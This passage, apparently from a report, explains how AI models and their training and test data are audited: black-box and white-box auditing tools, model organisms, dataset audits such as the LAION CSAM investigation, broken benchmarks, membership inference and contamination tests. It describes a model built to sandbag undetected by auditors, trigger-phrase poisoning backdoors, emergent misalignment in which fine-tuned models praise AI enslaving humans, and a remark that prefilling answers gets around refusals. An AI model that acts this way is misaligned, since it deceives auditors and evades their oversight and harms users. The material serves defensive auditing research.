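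An auditor's success also depends on what it already knows. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for, and when the question is whether a user is male or female, a random guess is right half the time. Real auditors often know much less. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box methods failed to expose a model's hidden loyalty until the auditors knew whom it favoured, although a check of the training data did find planted examples.

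### What counts as black-box access

"Black-box" access in these experiments includes more than most customers would expect. Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat, with standing instructions and follow-up questions, as similar to what most language model services provide. An outsider limited to plain chat has the same access as the agent that succeeded in 35.5% of runs, not the one that succeeded in 58.0%.

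The better tools require control over the exact text the model receives. A chat service normally adds hidden markers to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. The auditor must be able to remove these markers to have the model continue a plain text, and to move them to have it write the user's message. Cywiński and colleagues call completing a partly written user message a "non-standard" form of access. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this, but customers of a closed service can do only what its interface allows.

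Providers have some reason to withhold these options from the public, since writing the start of a model's answer is also a well-known way to get around its refusals. But they could offer them to selected auditors without exposing weights or training data, which would avoid most of the risks that worry Cen and Alur. An agreement for "black-box access" that doesn't list specific tools might leave out the most useful ones, so auditors should ask for them by name.

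### Planted behaviours and natural defects

A planted defect may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Narrow fine-tuning can leave obvious traces in a model's activations, as the experiments with financial advice showed. But the red team designed Cedar to escape detection, and nobody does this for most accidental defects. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model which decided for itself to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, while Cedar could underperform without reasoning about it. However, a model that made this decision might also adapt to the auditors' methods.

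In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a habit affects how easily it can be found. They gave small models one of three harmless habits: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They planted each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the habit much more easily in some versions than in others.

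One version was meant to resemble ordinary training. OLMo2-1B's training data is public, so the researchers could repeat one stage of its original training with some examples changed to fit the habit. The habit was often harder to find in the resulting model than in models that had it added afterwards. Habits were usually much harder still to find in models that had picked them up by training on another model's answers. No other training method made habits consistently easy or hard to find across different habits, tools and types of model.

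Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) show in *How to train your model organism*. They examined 80 published models that had learned a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught these models to answer only yes or no, and when someone asked one of them to explain its decision, it gave no reason. An auditor might conclude that it was concealing its rule, when training had simply stopped it from giving explanations. The models' scores for conversation had also fallen to 86% of the original model's.

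Wang and colleagues retrained the models with pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of the general abilities they had lost. The more a model recovered, the better an auditor could work out its rule with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words. Damage to a model's general abilities can therefore make a white-box tool look worse than it is, while the traces left by narrow fine-tuning can make it look better. Raising or lowering every published success rate would not correct for both errors.

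They therefore propose checking three things before using a model to test auditing tools: that it shows the planted behaviour, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its output and activations otherwise resemble the original's. To balance these aims, they mix the weights from before and after planting:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × weights after planting

Mixing a model's original weights with its weights after planting keeps only a fraction, q, of the change to each weight. If planting changed one weight from 2.0 to 3.0, then q = 0.7 gives 2.7. A lower q keeps more of the original model but weakens the behaviour. Wang and colleagues tried this on medical models with biases that could plausibly arise in ordinary training, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. Mixing preserved more of the models' abilities and made their output more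 natural.

The method of planting has such a large effect that a tool's success rate on these models is a poor estimate of its success rate on commercial ones. Failures can still be informative. Cedar shows that a model can underperform without leaving suspicious signs in its answers, and this one example refutes the claim that careful reading would always reveal sandbagging.

Shenoy and colleagues tested a case slightly closer to a natural defect. Their adapter normally describes behaviours that a model acquired after the adapter was trained, but an accidental defect could already be present in the starting model. They therefore repeated the experiment with two AuditBench models as the starting point. The adapter correctly described the planted behaviour in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added later. Without the adapter, neither model ever disclosed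 the behaviour.

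## What inspections of training and test sets find and miss

Experimenters who plant a behaviour in a model know what they put into its training data, but developers of commercial models collect much of theirs from the web, and nobody has read most of it. Reading a billion documents at one minute each, eight hours every day, would take one person about 5,700 years. Developers therefore have to check the collection, or corpus, by reading samples and running programs, and each method misses different things.

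### Examining a corpus too large to read

The easiest first step is to read the dataset's documentation. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and others proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, which records who collected the data, where it came from, and how they labelled and filtered it. An examiner often can't recover this information from the data itself, because she can't see what a filter removed, for instance. But a datasheet contains only what its authors knew and chose to write down.

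Reading a random sample works well for finding common faults. If 30 documents in a sample of 1,000 are spam, the examiner can be fairly confident that spam makes up between 2% and 4% of the corpus, however large it is. For rarer material, she can search an index like the one behind OLMoTrace, but she has to know which words to look for.

A classifier can look for a type of content instead of a phrase, but it produces many false alarms when the content is rare. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion contain stolen medical records. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless document in 1,000 will flag 900 real cases and about a million harmless ones. The developer can delete everything it flags and lose only 0.1% of the corpus, but to count the stolen records, someone has to check more than 1,000 flagged documents for each real case.

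Developers also look for duplicates, because a text that appears 500 times has more effect on training than one that appears once, and because copies of test questions may be among the training data. A program can divide each document into overlapping runs of five words and measure how many runs two documents share:

similarity = runs in both documents / runs in either document

Suppose two versions of a news story each have 500 different runs of text and share 450 of them. They have 550 different runs between them, so their similarity is 450/550, or 0.82. Comparing every pair of documents this way is impractical for a billion documents, which make about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. A method called MinHash avoids this by giving every possible run a random number and keeping only the lowest number in each document. The lowest number among the 550 runs is equally likely to belong to any of them, and the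 two documents have the same lowest number exactly when it belongs to one of the 450 shared runs. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity, 0.82. With 100 different random numberings, the two versions would match about 82 times, so the program needs only 100 numbers per document and can group documents that match on several of them. It still misses translations and thorough paraphrases because they share few runs with the original.

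### Models with public training data

Outsiders can do any of this only if they have the data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, along with their weights, training code and checkpoints from different stages of training. For Apertus, a family of models that Swiss universities released in 2025, the developers published the weights, checkpoints, training code and the scripts that prepare the training data from public sources.

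The Apertus developers also applied opt-outs to text that others had collected years earlier. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages to skip. Many blocked AI crawlers only after chatbots became popular, when public archives already held older copies of their pages. The developers checked each site's current robots.txt file and, if it blocked AI crawlers, removed the site's pages from the older archived text.

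An opt-out after training can affect only later models. Opt-outs also apply to individual websites, so they don't protect an author whose article someone has copied to a site that allows crawlers. Because the preparation scripts are public, outsiders can at least check which rules the developers applied.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

The best-known audit of a public training set examined LAION-5B, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The non-profit LAION compiled the dataset from a public index of the web. It has more than 5.85 billion entries, each with a text and a link to an image. The day before the audit appeared, LAION (2023) stressed that the dataset contained no images and that LAION had developed its own filters for it.

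In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) looked for links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory couldn't check the images by eye. Most US institutions may not legally view such material even to verify it, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Researchers therefore rely on perceptual hashing, which turns each image into a short fingerprint that software such as PhotoDNA compares with those of known abuse images.

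The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned'* reports that it found more than 3,000 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside specialists confirmed about a third of them. The team examined only about 0.5% of the dataset, so these figures can't serve as an estimate for the whole. Fingerprint matching can't identify an image that nobody has reported before, and an auditor can't check an image whose link no longer works, although someone who downloaded it two years earlier may still have it.

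LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a revised version, Re-LAION-5B. LAION (2024) says it checked the entries against lists of links and image fingerprints from organisations including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. It removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. LAION claims only to have removed "known links to suspected CSAM", and checking against lists can't support a broader claim.

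The revision did not change models that developers had already trained on the original dataset. The Stanford report recommended that generators trained on LAION-5B "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible". Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and were often used to make abusive images. By the time the revised dataset came out, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. The audit didn't measure how much these images contributed to what the generators could draw.

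### Wrong labels and broken tests

Test sets are much smaller than training sets, so people can check a large part of them by hand. A fault in a test set also affects the results of every model tested on it. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used collections of images, texts and sounds. They used a program to find suspicious labels and paid people to check them.

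The program uses a model's predictions for examples the model wasn't trained on. If a photograph has the label "cheetah" but the model gives "tiger" a probability of 0.90 and "cheetah" only 0.05, the margin is 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85, and the photograph goes near the top of the list of suspicious examples. The program sets the length of the list by estimating how often people confuse each pair of labels. Five workers then looked at each example on the list, and Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. For two very large datasets, the workers checked only a random part of the list.

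About half of the suspicious labels were wrong. The average error rate was at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. On ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, but a majority agreed on the program's replacement for only 1,428 of these. Another 597 images fit both labels, for example because they showed two different objects. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program hadn't flagged. If a model has learned the same mistake that people made when labeling the data, its predictions will match the wrong labels and the program won't flag them.

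In SWE-bench, a model is given the description of a real problem in an open-source program and asked to fix the code, which is then checked with hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experts select 500 of these tasks for SWE-bench Verified, with three people reviewing each candidate. Even so, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited.

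In one faulty task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem correctly fails if it gives its function another name. In another task, the tests cover three problems that the original programmer fixed together, but the description covers only one of them.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated earlier. Auditing only the tasks that a model fails also helps find tests that reject correct answers, but it can easily miss tests that accept wrong ones.

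In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it later audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks and ran their tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

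The engineers were more than twice as likely as the agents to pick out tests that let incomplete solutions pass. A model had already passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Tests that accept incomplete solutions may help explain this. The model could also have guessed the unstated requirements or learned the solutions in training.

### How a correction changes published scores

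Correcting a test set doesn't change any model, but it can change which one a buyer would choose. Suppose a test has 1,000 images and 60 of them have the wrong label:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 images with correct labels | 800 | 810 |
| Answers that match the 60 wrong labels | 30 | 10 |
| Published score | 83% | 82% |
| Right answers on the 60 images after correction | 20 | 40 |
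| Corrected score | 82% | 85% |

Model A scored higher only because it had learned to make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the images. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones did. Correcting the errors in ImageNet did not change the ranking of models. But when they removed correctly labelled images until the share of mislabelled ones had risen by just 6%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. A company whose test data has more errors than ImageNet could therefore easily pick the wrong model.

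FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, has had a much larger correction. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which introduced the set, reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

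The 2024 estimate came from a random sample, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The reviewers probably missed errors, since a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve. A sample can only show how often reviewers notice a fault. OpenAI also says better models have made such faults easier to find.

Nobody can work out a model's score on the corrected FrontierMath from its old total alone. Suppose a model solved 15 of the 50 hardest problems, known as Tier 4, for a published score of 30%. Epoch AI removed seven of these problems and corrected 12, which leaves 31 unchanged. If all 15 solutions were to unchanged problems, the new score is 35% (15 of 43) if the model can't solve any of the corrected problems and 63% (27 of 43) if it can solve them all. Where only the answer key was wrong, Epoch AI can mark the old answers again if it kept them. Where the question itself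 has changed, somebody has to run the model again, and its provider may have withdrawn it. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts, reports that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. Epoch AI has recalculated scores for only some models, so older figures in press reports may have no corrected equivalent.

It is hard to keep a test both fair and open to inspection, as the two benchmarks also show. The SWE-bench problems and their solutions are public, so anyone can audit them, but OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of them. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, which makes leaks less likely but prevents most mathematicians from checking the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, although its own models are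 tested on the benchmark.

### A few documents among a billion

Wrong labels and broken tests were common enough for a modest effort to find them. Training data can also contain a harmful group of documents that is much too small for a random sample to catch. If 250 such documents sit among a billion, and an examiner reads a million documents drawn at random, her chance of seeing at least one is

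1 − (1 − 250/10⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.25) ≈ 0.22

An inspector who read one document a minute would work full-time for about eight years and still have a 78% chance of finding no harmful documents. To raise her chance of success to 95%, she would need to read about 12 million documents, which would take a century. She would also have to recognise a harmful document when she saw it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack's success depends far more on the number of harmful documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents through the training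 data. Each harmful document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase, and ended with several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write nonsense whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest model's training data, or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed a rate of 0.1%, which would have required 260 million tokens.

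This makes random sampling less useful as datasets grow. An examiner who reads a million documents has a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 million, 22% in a corpus of a billion and 2.5% in a corpus of ten billion. The billion-document case goes beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. Their largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, while leading developers train on trillions. A more complicated behaviour might also take more documents to plant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German.

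A program could have caught the documents in the main experiment fairly easily, because long strings of random tokens look nothing like normal writing. A page that switches from English to German after an odd phrase would stand out less. An examiner could search for rare phrases that recur in unrelated documents, but ordinary text contains a huge number of these, such as product names and legal notices. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the dataset is often small enough for people to read in full. They fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, so a careful reader would at least have seen the harmful answers.

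### Numbers that pass on a preference

Reading every document isn't always enough either. In 2025 Alex Cloud and others described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain and repeat the experiment:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
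2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

An inspector who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers, and searches for banned words or duplicates would find nothing unusual. The numbers do carry a signal, because the teacher's instruction slightly changed which digits it chose. Schrodi and others, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect depends on the tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ. When they left those tokens out of the fine-tuning, the preference no longer passed to the student. An inspector with both models could therefore look for these tokens, but would first need to know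 which model wrote the data and what instructions it received, which a good datasheet would record.

How much this matters in practice is disputed. Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile result of one common method of fine-tuning, known as LoRA. Instead of changing a whole table of weights W₀, LoRA leaves it alone and learns two much smaller tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

Here r is the rank, which determines the size of the small tables, and α controls the size of the change. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, but at rank 8 the two small tables together contain only 64,000 numbers.

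The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with published weights, at different ranks, using a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before fine-tuning, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards it did so in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions. At rank 32, the figure fell from 50% to 13% if the student had the standard instructions during fine-tuning but none during the test.

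These results explain why someone might fail to reproduce the effect, and they suggest that a preference is less likely to spread this way unnoticed through ordinary development. But LoRA is common, and a developer who tests a student without the standing instructions it had in training could miss a trait that customers later see. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation applies there.

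### Faults with unexpected effects

In other cases an inspector can see that something is wrong with the data but can't predict how it will affect the model. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They expected the model to write insecure code, and it did so more than 80% of the time.

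But the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming changed too. It sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave violent advice or praised Nazi ideology. On selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave such harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment and report that it surprised researchers in the field.

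A control experiment shows why inspecting the code would not have been enough. Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for security flaws, for example to teach a class. This model didn't become broadly harmful. A program that scans code for flaws would have given the same result for both datasets. They suggest that the models behaved differently because of the intention the answers seem to express, since an assistant that secretly inserts flaws is harming its user, while one that supplies them for a class isn't.

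Later work they cite supports part of this explanation. Researchers compared models before and after such training using sparse autoencoders and found that it strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which became active even on questions unrelated to code. They also found that emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples contained insecure code. Diluting the bad examples with good ones can therefore prevent this, at least in that experiment, but clean data did little to protect Souly and colleagues' models from a backdoor. An inspector who knows only the number of bad documents, or only their share of the data, can't tell how much harm to expect.

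Betley and colleagues also repeated the number experiment with a harmful teacher. They told GPT-4o to be evil and misaligned, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed the instruction from the resulting 14,927 examples. Someone reading these examples might have noticed something wrong, because numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. Models trained on the lists gave harmful answers much more often to questions formatted like the training examples than to ordinary questions.

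To learn how a dataset will affect a model, a developer can train one on it and test that model with questions well outside the dataset's subject. The result depends on which model is used. Betley and colleagues saw almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but about 20% harmful answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. A trial run on a small model to save money could therefore make the data look safer than it is.

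## Checking training data that the developer does not release

Reading samples, searching for phrases and training a trial model all require the data, and few developers of large language models publish theirs. A novelist who suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her book can look for traces of the book in the chatbot's behaviour. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such traces would appear if the company had not used the book. The company can also supply evidence of which data it used, but the novelist then has to consider whether a false account would have passed the same checks.

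### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) states the basic problem of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, using black-box access to the model. One of the paper's datasets came from hospital discharges, where a record's presence in the data reveals that the person had been in hospital.

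The simplest test, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as an illustration, measures the model's loss on a record. Training reduces the loss on training examples, so a record with a low loss is more likely to have been in the training data. The examiner chooses a cut-off and flags every record whose loss is below it. But a page full of clichés also has a low loss, whether or not the model was trained on it.

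Suppose an examiner tries two tests on 100,000 members and 100,000 non-members:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged (true positives) | 60,000 | 1,000 |
| Non-members flagged (false positives) | 40,000 | 1 |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 50.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 99.9% |

Test B is hardly more accurate than a coin toss, but it is much more useful to the novelist than test A. If test B flags her book, she has strong evidence. If test A flags it, the company can reply that the test also flags 40% of the books the company never used. Researchers therefore measure the share of members a test catches when its false-positive rate is very low. Many also report the AUC, which is the chance that a random member looks more suspicious than a random non-member. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because the AUC averages over all possible cut-offs,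 it can fail to show how useful a test like B is.

### Results on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) evaluated such tests on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and public training data. They tried the loss and four refinements of it. One refinement subtracts a second model's loss on the same text, to correct for text that is easy for any model to predict.

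No test reached an AUC above 0.6, except on computer code from GitHub. The best AUC on a mixture of all the sources was 0.558. The reported share of training texts detected at a false-positive rate of 1% followed a similar pattern.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Developers usually train on an enormous amount of text and go through it only about once, so a single document leaves little trace in the model. Documents outside the training data are also hard to tell from those in it, because their text overlaps. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in a Wikipedia article outside the training data also appeared somewhere in that data. For medical papers, the average was 41%.

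Earlier studies had reported better results, but many had taken their non-members from a later period than their members, so a test could succeed by distinguishing old text from new. Duan and colleagues also found that when they changed a few words in a training document, the tests often classified it as a non-member more confidently than they did real non-members. The tests would therefore probably not detect that a company had trained on a slightly altered copy of the novel.

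These were cheap tests, and a more expensive one might have done better. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried one of the strongest known methods, LiRA. The examiner trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of documents. For any one document, about half the reference models have seen it and half haven't, so she can compare the two groups:

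score = probability of the target model's loss among models that saw the document / probability of that loss among models that didn't

Suppose the loss averages 2.9 in the first group and 3.0 in the second, and varies between training runs by about 0.1 in both. If the target model's loss is 2.9, the score is about 1.65, which is only weak evidence that the target was trained on the document.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each main test. With the usual single pass through the data, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. For a small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when they used two passes through half as much data.

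In one experiment, half the documents in the pool were members of the training data. Of the 1,000 that LiRA most confidently classified as members, 713 were members and 287 were not. Changing the order of the training data could also change how LiRA classified a single document.

An outsider usually can't train 128 copies of a commercial model, so these results suggest an upper limit for the tests she could run with less computing power, at least on models of this size. Tests on much larger models may reveal more. In the same study, tests worked better on larger models when the amount of training data stayed the same, but showed no steady trend when the data grew with the model.

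### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

A better test wouldn't solve the novelist's problem, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To convince a judge, she has to show that her result would be very unlikely if the company hadn't used her book:

false-positive rate = P(the test flags the book, given that the company trained without it)

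To measure this, she would have to train the company's model many times without the book. She doesn't know what else is in the training data, and couldn't afford the training runs even if she did.

She could instead measure how often the test flags books she knows the company didn't use. But this rate differs from the chance of wrongly flagging her own book, which may be unusually easy to predict for reasons unrelated to training. She can't learn that from the other books. Suitable books are also difficult to find. If she picks books from after the model's training, they will mention newer events, which are harder for the model to predict. She can reduce the difference by comparing texts published just before and just after the end of data collection, but this doesn't help with a book that came out ten years earlier. The company may also have collected that type of text long before its official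 cut-off date.

A third option is to compare the published text with versions the author held back. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A company then trains a model on Wikipedia but not on the novels. The model will still give the text with "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the same text with "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has many articles about Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed what other people wrote, so a model can give the published version a higher probability without having been trained on it. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a novel is poor evidence that the company trained it on that novel.

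### Testing many documents together

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership tests work on language models only when the examiner tests many documents at once. Researchers call this dataset inference. For example, a publisher with thousands of articles can combine the weak evidence from each that the model was trained on it.

Suppose the loss on a training document is lower than on a comparable unseen document by an average of 0.1 standard deviations. For a single document, that corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.53. Now the publisher compares 2,000 published articles with 2,000 similar ones that it never published. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/2,000), or about 0.032, so

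0.1 / 0.032 ≈ 3.2 standard errors

Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

But combining documents reduces only random error. If better editing made the published articles 0.1 standard deviations easier to predict than the unpublished ones, the calculation would give the same result for a company that had used none of the published articles. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work on dataset inference, and also object that published articles influence other text. Adding more documents makes the result look more certain but addresses neither objection.

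### Marks planted in advance

The publisher can avoid these problems if it prepares before the company collects the data. It makes a list of 1,000 random strings, such as "vR8xJ4tG", picks one at random, and hides it in the code of its web pages, where crawlers will find it but readers won't. After the company releases its model, the publisher computes the model's loss on each of the 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

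If the company never used the pages, the model's weights don't depend on which string the publisher picked. The real string is then equally likely to have any rank. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the publisher makes an accusation only when the real string is among the lowest k of N strings,

false-positive rate ≤ k/N

With N = 1,000 and k = 10, the publisher would wrongly accuse a company at most 1% of the time. It doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or retrain the model. The proof requires that the publisher chose at random, which it could show by depositing the list with a third party beforehand. The string also mustn't affect other text in the training data. A meaningless hidden string is unlikely to influence what people write, but another website could copy the page containing it. The test would then show that the company had used the text, but not that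 the company had taken it from the publisher's site.

The method has no comparable limit on false negatives. It can miss a document used in training if the company removed the hidden text first, or if the string appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. It also does not work for books and articles that companies collected before the marks were added.

A watermark is spread through the text itself. A program picks a secret random set of words and uses them slightly more often when generating the text, and the owner later checks whether the suspect model also uses them more often. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when only 5% of the training text carries the watermark. For a fine-tuning dataset, 5% is a small amount of text, but no single publisher is likely to supply 5% of the text used for pretraining.

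### The order of the questions in a test

Test sets sometimes contain a random mark that nobody planted on purpose, such as the order of questions that were shuffled before publication. A model that never saw the published file would favour that order only by chance. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to check whether a developer trained on the test.

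The examiner joins the questions in their published order and records the probability the model gives to the whole text. She then does the same for m random orders. Let r be the number of random orders that are more probable than the published one.

p = (r + 1) / (m + 1)

If she tries 999 random orders and the published order beats all of them, p = 1/1,000 = 0.001. Without a leak, the published order is like any other random order, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. If four random orders beat it, p = 5/1,000 = 0.005. The probability that there was no leak also depends on how plausible a leak was to begin with, so it isn't the same as the p-value.

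With 999 random orders, p can't fall below 0.001 however obvious the leak is. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version. They divide the test into groups of neighbouring questions, 50 in their experiments, and shuffle only within each group:

s = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

If there was no leak, s should average zero across the groups. A standard statistical test then shows how unlikely the observed average would be in that case, and it reaches a very small p-value with far fewer shuffles.

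They trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on 20 billion tokens that included ten known test sets, most with about 1,000 questions or fewer. The method detected all seven test sets that appeared at least ten times in the data and missed all three that appeared once. For one test set that appeared ten times, the p-value was 0.009 with the first version of the method and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with the second. In further experiments, the limit of detection was around four copies.

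The researchers found little sign of widespread leaks when they tested models that other groups had released by 2023, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. Across about 30 such tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that low about 3% of the time, so the researchers don't treat it as proof.

The guarantee fails if the order of the questions is meaningful, for example if they are numbered or get harder. The test also can't detect a leak if the developer shuffled or paraphrased the questions before training. The examiner needs the model's probabilities for text she supplies, which a service that returns only written answers doesn't provide, even though Oren and colleagues call their setting black-box.

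### Books that a model has memorised

If a model can reproduce long passages of a novel word for word, the novelist doesn't need a subtle test to show that it was trained on the novel's text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this kind of memorisation for 14 models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

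The table covers three models known to have been trained on Books3. It shows the share of each book that lies in 50-token passages that the model has at least a 1% chance of reproducing exactly when given the text just before them.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

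A probability of 1% is very high for a 50-token passage, since a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would get all 50 right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training. In the book they describe in most detail, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. False positives are therefore much less of a concern with this method than with membership tests, and Zhang and colleagues accept reproduction of long, distinctive passages as sound evidence that a model was trained on them.

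Like a match in OLMoTrace, a memorised passage doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model had still memorised four short parts of one book. These were famous quotations, including a passage from the King James Bible, and the model had probably learned them from other sources. Quotation in other sources is a much less plausible explanation when a model has memorised nearly all of a novel.

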